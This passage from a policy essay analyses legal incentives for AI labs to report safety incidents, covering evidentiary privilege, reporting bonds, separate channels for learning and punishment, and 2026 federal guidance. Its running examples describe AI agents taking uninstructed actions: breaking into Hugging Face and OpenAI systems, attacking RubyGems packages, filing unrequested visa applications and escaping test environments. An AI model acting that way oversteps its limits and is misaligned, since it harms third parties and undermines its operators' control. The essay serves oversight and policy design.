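If the report had an evidentiary privilege, the hospital's lawyers could still request the alert and question the staff who dismissed it. A broader bar would also exclude evidence that the lawyers found only because they had read the report. The FAA gives pilots this kind of protection against its own penalties. For an AI lab, such a bar could come close to immunity, because without the report the hospital might never have known about the alert.

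In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal law that keeps road safety data out of court if local governments collected it to apply for money to fix dangerous roads. The Court held that the law protects documents made or gathered for that program but does not let a sheriff withhold accident reports written for ordinary police work. An AI law could similarly protect the analysis a lab writes for the government but leave the lab's original logs available to plaintiffs.

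Confidentiality depends partly on public records laws. California exempts the critical safety incident reports it receives under SB 53 from its public records law. But a plaintiff can still ask a court to make the lab produce its own copy, so a lab that fears lawsuits also needs a rule against using the reports in court.

### A deposit for honest reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of these ideas. It proposes that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts. It suggests encouraging this with measures such as a bond, a deposit that developers get back if they take part in good faith.

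A bond could help with near misses, which relief from liability does little to bring out. Suppose a regulator keeps the bond, B, only if it discovers that a lab has hidden something. Using the earlier symbols, a lab then reports an incident if

sD + K < q(D + B).

A near miss creates no liability, so D is zero and the condition becomes K < qB. If reporting costs the lab $10 million in competitive harm and the detection probability is 30%, the bond must be larger than about $33 million. At a detection probability of 5%, it must exceed $200 million. A bond gives a lab something to lose by concealing an incident in which nobody was hurt, but someone still needs to look for concealed incidents, because the required bond grows as detection becomes less likely.

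Someone would also have to decide what counts as good faith. A lab that reported late because it misunderstood an alert might lose its bond, and if labs expected that, some would try to hide the delay. Few labs would volunteer to put $200 million at risk, so the government would need to make the bond compulsory or tie it to something labs want, such as government contracts.

### Separate channels for learning and punishment

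Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and health care. They describe each system by seven features:

- its purpose
- who submits and receives reports
- whether the reports concern safety, rights or security
- how close an event must have come to causing harm
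- whether reporting is voluntary
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

An incident reporting system can aim to help an industry learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, and this choice affects most of the others. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Companies won't volunteer much to an agency that may fine them for it, but promising never to fine them would prevent the agency from holding them responsible. A government that wants both may therefore need separate systems.

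An AI regulator could take protected reports of near misses through one channel and investigate serious incidents through another, but one event may belong in both. The alerts before the Hugging Face breach were near misses until the agents got in. If OpenAI had filed a protected report about the June alert, investigators would have wanted to read it in July. Labs would write such reports with investigators in mind if investigators could read them. Without access, investigators would have to repeat some of the work, though they could still demand the logs.

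Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of those reports come through one central system, but air traffic employees supply 7% of them and add information to another 7%. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers.

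Information about AI incidents is also scattered across organizations. Hugging Face had records of the intrusion, RubyGems had the malicious packages, and the testing firm Irregular knew about Gemini's break-ins before Google did. A reporting channel open to all of them would give the regulator more than one account of each incident. It would also make incidents that labs don't report more likely to be detected, giving labs more reason to report them.

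### Protection for labs that find their own failures

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a safe harbor that resembles the EPA's audit policy. A lab qualifies only if its audits find the violation and it promptly discloses and corrects it. This rewards labs for looking for violations, so it partly addresses Polinsky and Shavell's concern that companies will avoid tests whose results they must disclose.

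The conditions would have applied differently to OpenAI's incidents. Outside researchers traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, so the company could not have claimed to have found it first unless it had a record of finding it earlier. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself by reviewing old agent runs, but it waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, which probably would not count as prompt.

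The proposal's exception for serious cases is sensible if the protection would excuse harm to other people. But it leaves labs with the least protection for the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. Regulators can also reduce penalties only when there has been a violation. None of the 2026 incidents clearly broke an AI safety law, so regulators had few penalties to reduce.

### A safe harbor alongside a duty to report

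To address that gap, GovAI's policy brief of September 18, 2026 recommends making labs report both incidents and near misses, including those that occur while a lab is training, testing or using a model internally. Labs would have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would look into serious cases. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible for an action. Governments would try out safe harbors, to encourage candid and early reports, only after these measures were in place.

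In this design, the law already requires labs to report, so the safe harbor is an incentive to report sooner or in more detail. A lab could meet its legal duty with two vague sentences, but to earn protection it might have to explain which warnings its staff saw, what they decided and how often the same thing had happened before.

The other recommendations should also allow the safe harbor to encourage disclosure with a smaller reduction in penalties, because preserved data and better attribution make concealed incidents more likely to come to light. The Frontier Model Forum would still leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

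A pilot would have to show whether protection changes what labs report. Counting reports is not enough, because more reports may just mean more incidents. A better measure is the share of incidents a lab reports, which inspectors could estimate by searching a random sample of its preserved logs. For example, they might find 40 incidents from the year before the pilot, 10 of which the lab had reported, and 40 from the pilot year, 24 of which it had reported. The share reported would have risen from 25% to 60%. An increase in incidents could not explain that rise, though other changes, such as better monitoring, might explain some of it.

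### From a demand in October to a memorandum in December

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions, including filing 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told AI developers to report such incidents at once and repair any damage without delay. No general federal law required this. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for labs to report incidents to the government.

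The next day, the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) published ten voluntary practices for labs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. Actions directed by the operator or an attacker do not count as uninstructed. An incident can meet the definition even if it affects nobody outside the lab.

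A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. For example, engineers might discover that agents in a test environment had an open route to the internet for a week but never used it. An agent's escape could count as a control incident even if it did no damage, although many people would call that a near miss.

These definitions cover much more than SB 53. The Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold because it injured nobody. The definitions do not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to someone in distress, because the chatbot is answering a user and not acting as an agent outside its instructions.

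The practices include keeping evidence, notifying the government and affected parties, and sharing information with the public. The law does not require labs to follow them, and a lab that does creates a record that a plaintiff may later use.

At a November 12 meeting of Trump's AI task force, Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to a Reuters story that The Express Tribune published as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). As a separate topic, members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to reveal attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

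The task force then urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the think tank CSIS. The task force also wanted clearer reporting rules with less duplication.

The White House followed with a presidential memorandum on December 7. It instructs agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and reporting (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). They must then take whatever lawful steps are needed to encourage companies to share information. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12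 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). Press accounts from the following day do not mention any agency that had already changed its rules or protected a company.

### Whom the federal offer covers, and for how long

Most accounts suggest that the offer is mainly for companies that hackers attack. Newsroom America describes limits on liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) quotes the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, addressing the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", which could include AI labs. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, presents the November recommendation as an offer to AI companies, but it gets the date of the meeting wrong. The Reuters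 account is more reliable and mentions legal protection only for infrastructure.

The October guidance distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which an AI system is the source. In the Hugging Face case, Hugging Face was the target and OpenAI's agents were the source. An offer of protection for reporting cybersecurity incidents plainly suits Hugging Face. OpenAI might qualify for the part of the episode in which its agents broke into its own systems, but it is less clear that it could get protection for reporting what they did to Hugging Face.

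Accounts also disagree about the 12 months. Stan describes a year in which agencies are to encourage sharing. The News International treats it as the period the memorandum covers, and calls the measure a temporary fix in case Congress lets the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats expire. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the Bloomberg story, reports that agencies must prepare their measures within the year. If so, some companies might have no protection until December 2027.

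Before approving a report, a company's lawyers would want to know which reading is right and what happens to the report after the year ends. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties, so if the promise only suspended enforcement for one year, the agency could still seek them for up to four years afterward. A promise never to penalize a company for an incident it reported during the year would give the company much more protection.

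### Reports that only officials read

A confidential report doesn't help people who are never told about it. The volunteers and companies that depend on RubyGems wanted to know who had attacked it, and parents can benefit from knowing that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations. Protection could even reduce what the public learns if a lab that would have published its findings sends them to an agency instead.

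The usual reply is that the agency can publish lessons without naming companies. California must do this every year from 2027 for the critical safety incidents reported to it, though few incidents may meet its threshold. Leaving out names also gives companies little anonymity when only a handful of them build the most advanced models.

Dividing the report into public and confidential parts may work better. The lab would warn anyone affected and publish what failed, how often it failed and how to prevent it. The confidential part would cover who noticed what and why they decided as they did. For OpenAI's finding about long conversations, the public part would include the failure rate and the number of messages. Plaintiffs could use the public part, but it would contain less evidence about whether anyone had been careless. The public also could not judge how well the lab had been managed, which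 voters and customers may want to know.

### Protection for careless labs

Most proposals exclude reckless or deliberate misconduct but still protect ordinary negligence. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue had looked into the alert first, so a court might find their decision negligent but would be less likely to find it reckless. If a safe harbor covered private lawsuits, Hugging Face could lose a valid claim because OpenAI had filed a report.

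A government can avoid this by waiving only its own penalties. Hugging Face could then still sue, as passengers can when the FAA waives a pilot's penalty. The waiver would weaken deterrence somewhat, but the government could limit this effect by refusing waivers to labs that repeat the same failure.

This answer weakens the lab's protection, because a promise from one agency does not bind the hospital in the earlier example, an injured user or a state. Florida's attorney general is already suing OpenAI, and a presidential memorandum cannot stop that suit or keep OpenAI's reports out of it. A safe harbor that gave labs fuller protection from such cases would take more away from the people bringing them.

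Barring the report from use in court is a reasonable compromise, since plaintiffs can still sue and use most of the evidence. Only a legislature can reliably provide this protection. In *Pierce County v. Guillen*, the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to keep certain road safety documents out of both state and federal courts, so Congress could probably do the same for AI incident reports. Without such a law, a lab that sends a candid report to a federal agency has to assume that a plaintiff's lawyer will eventually read it.
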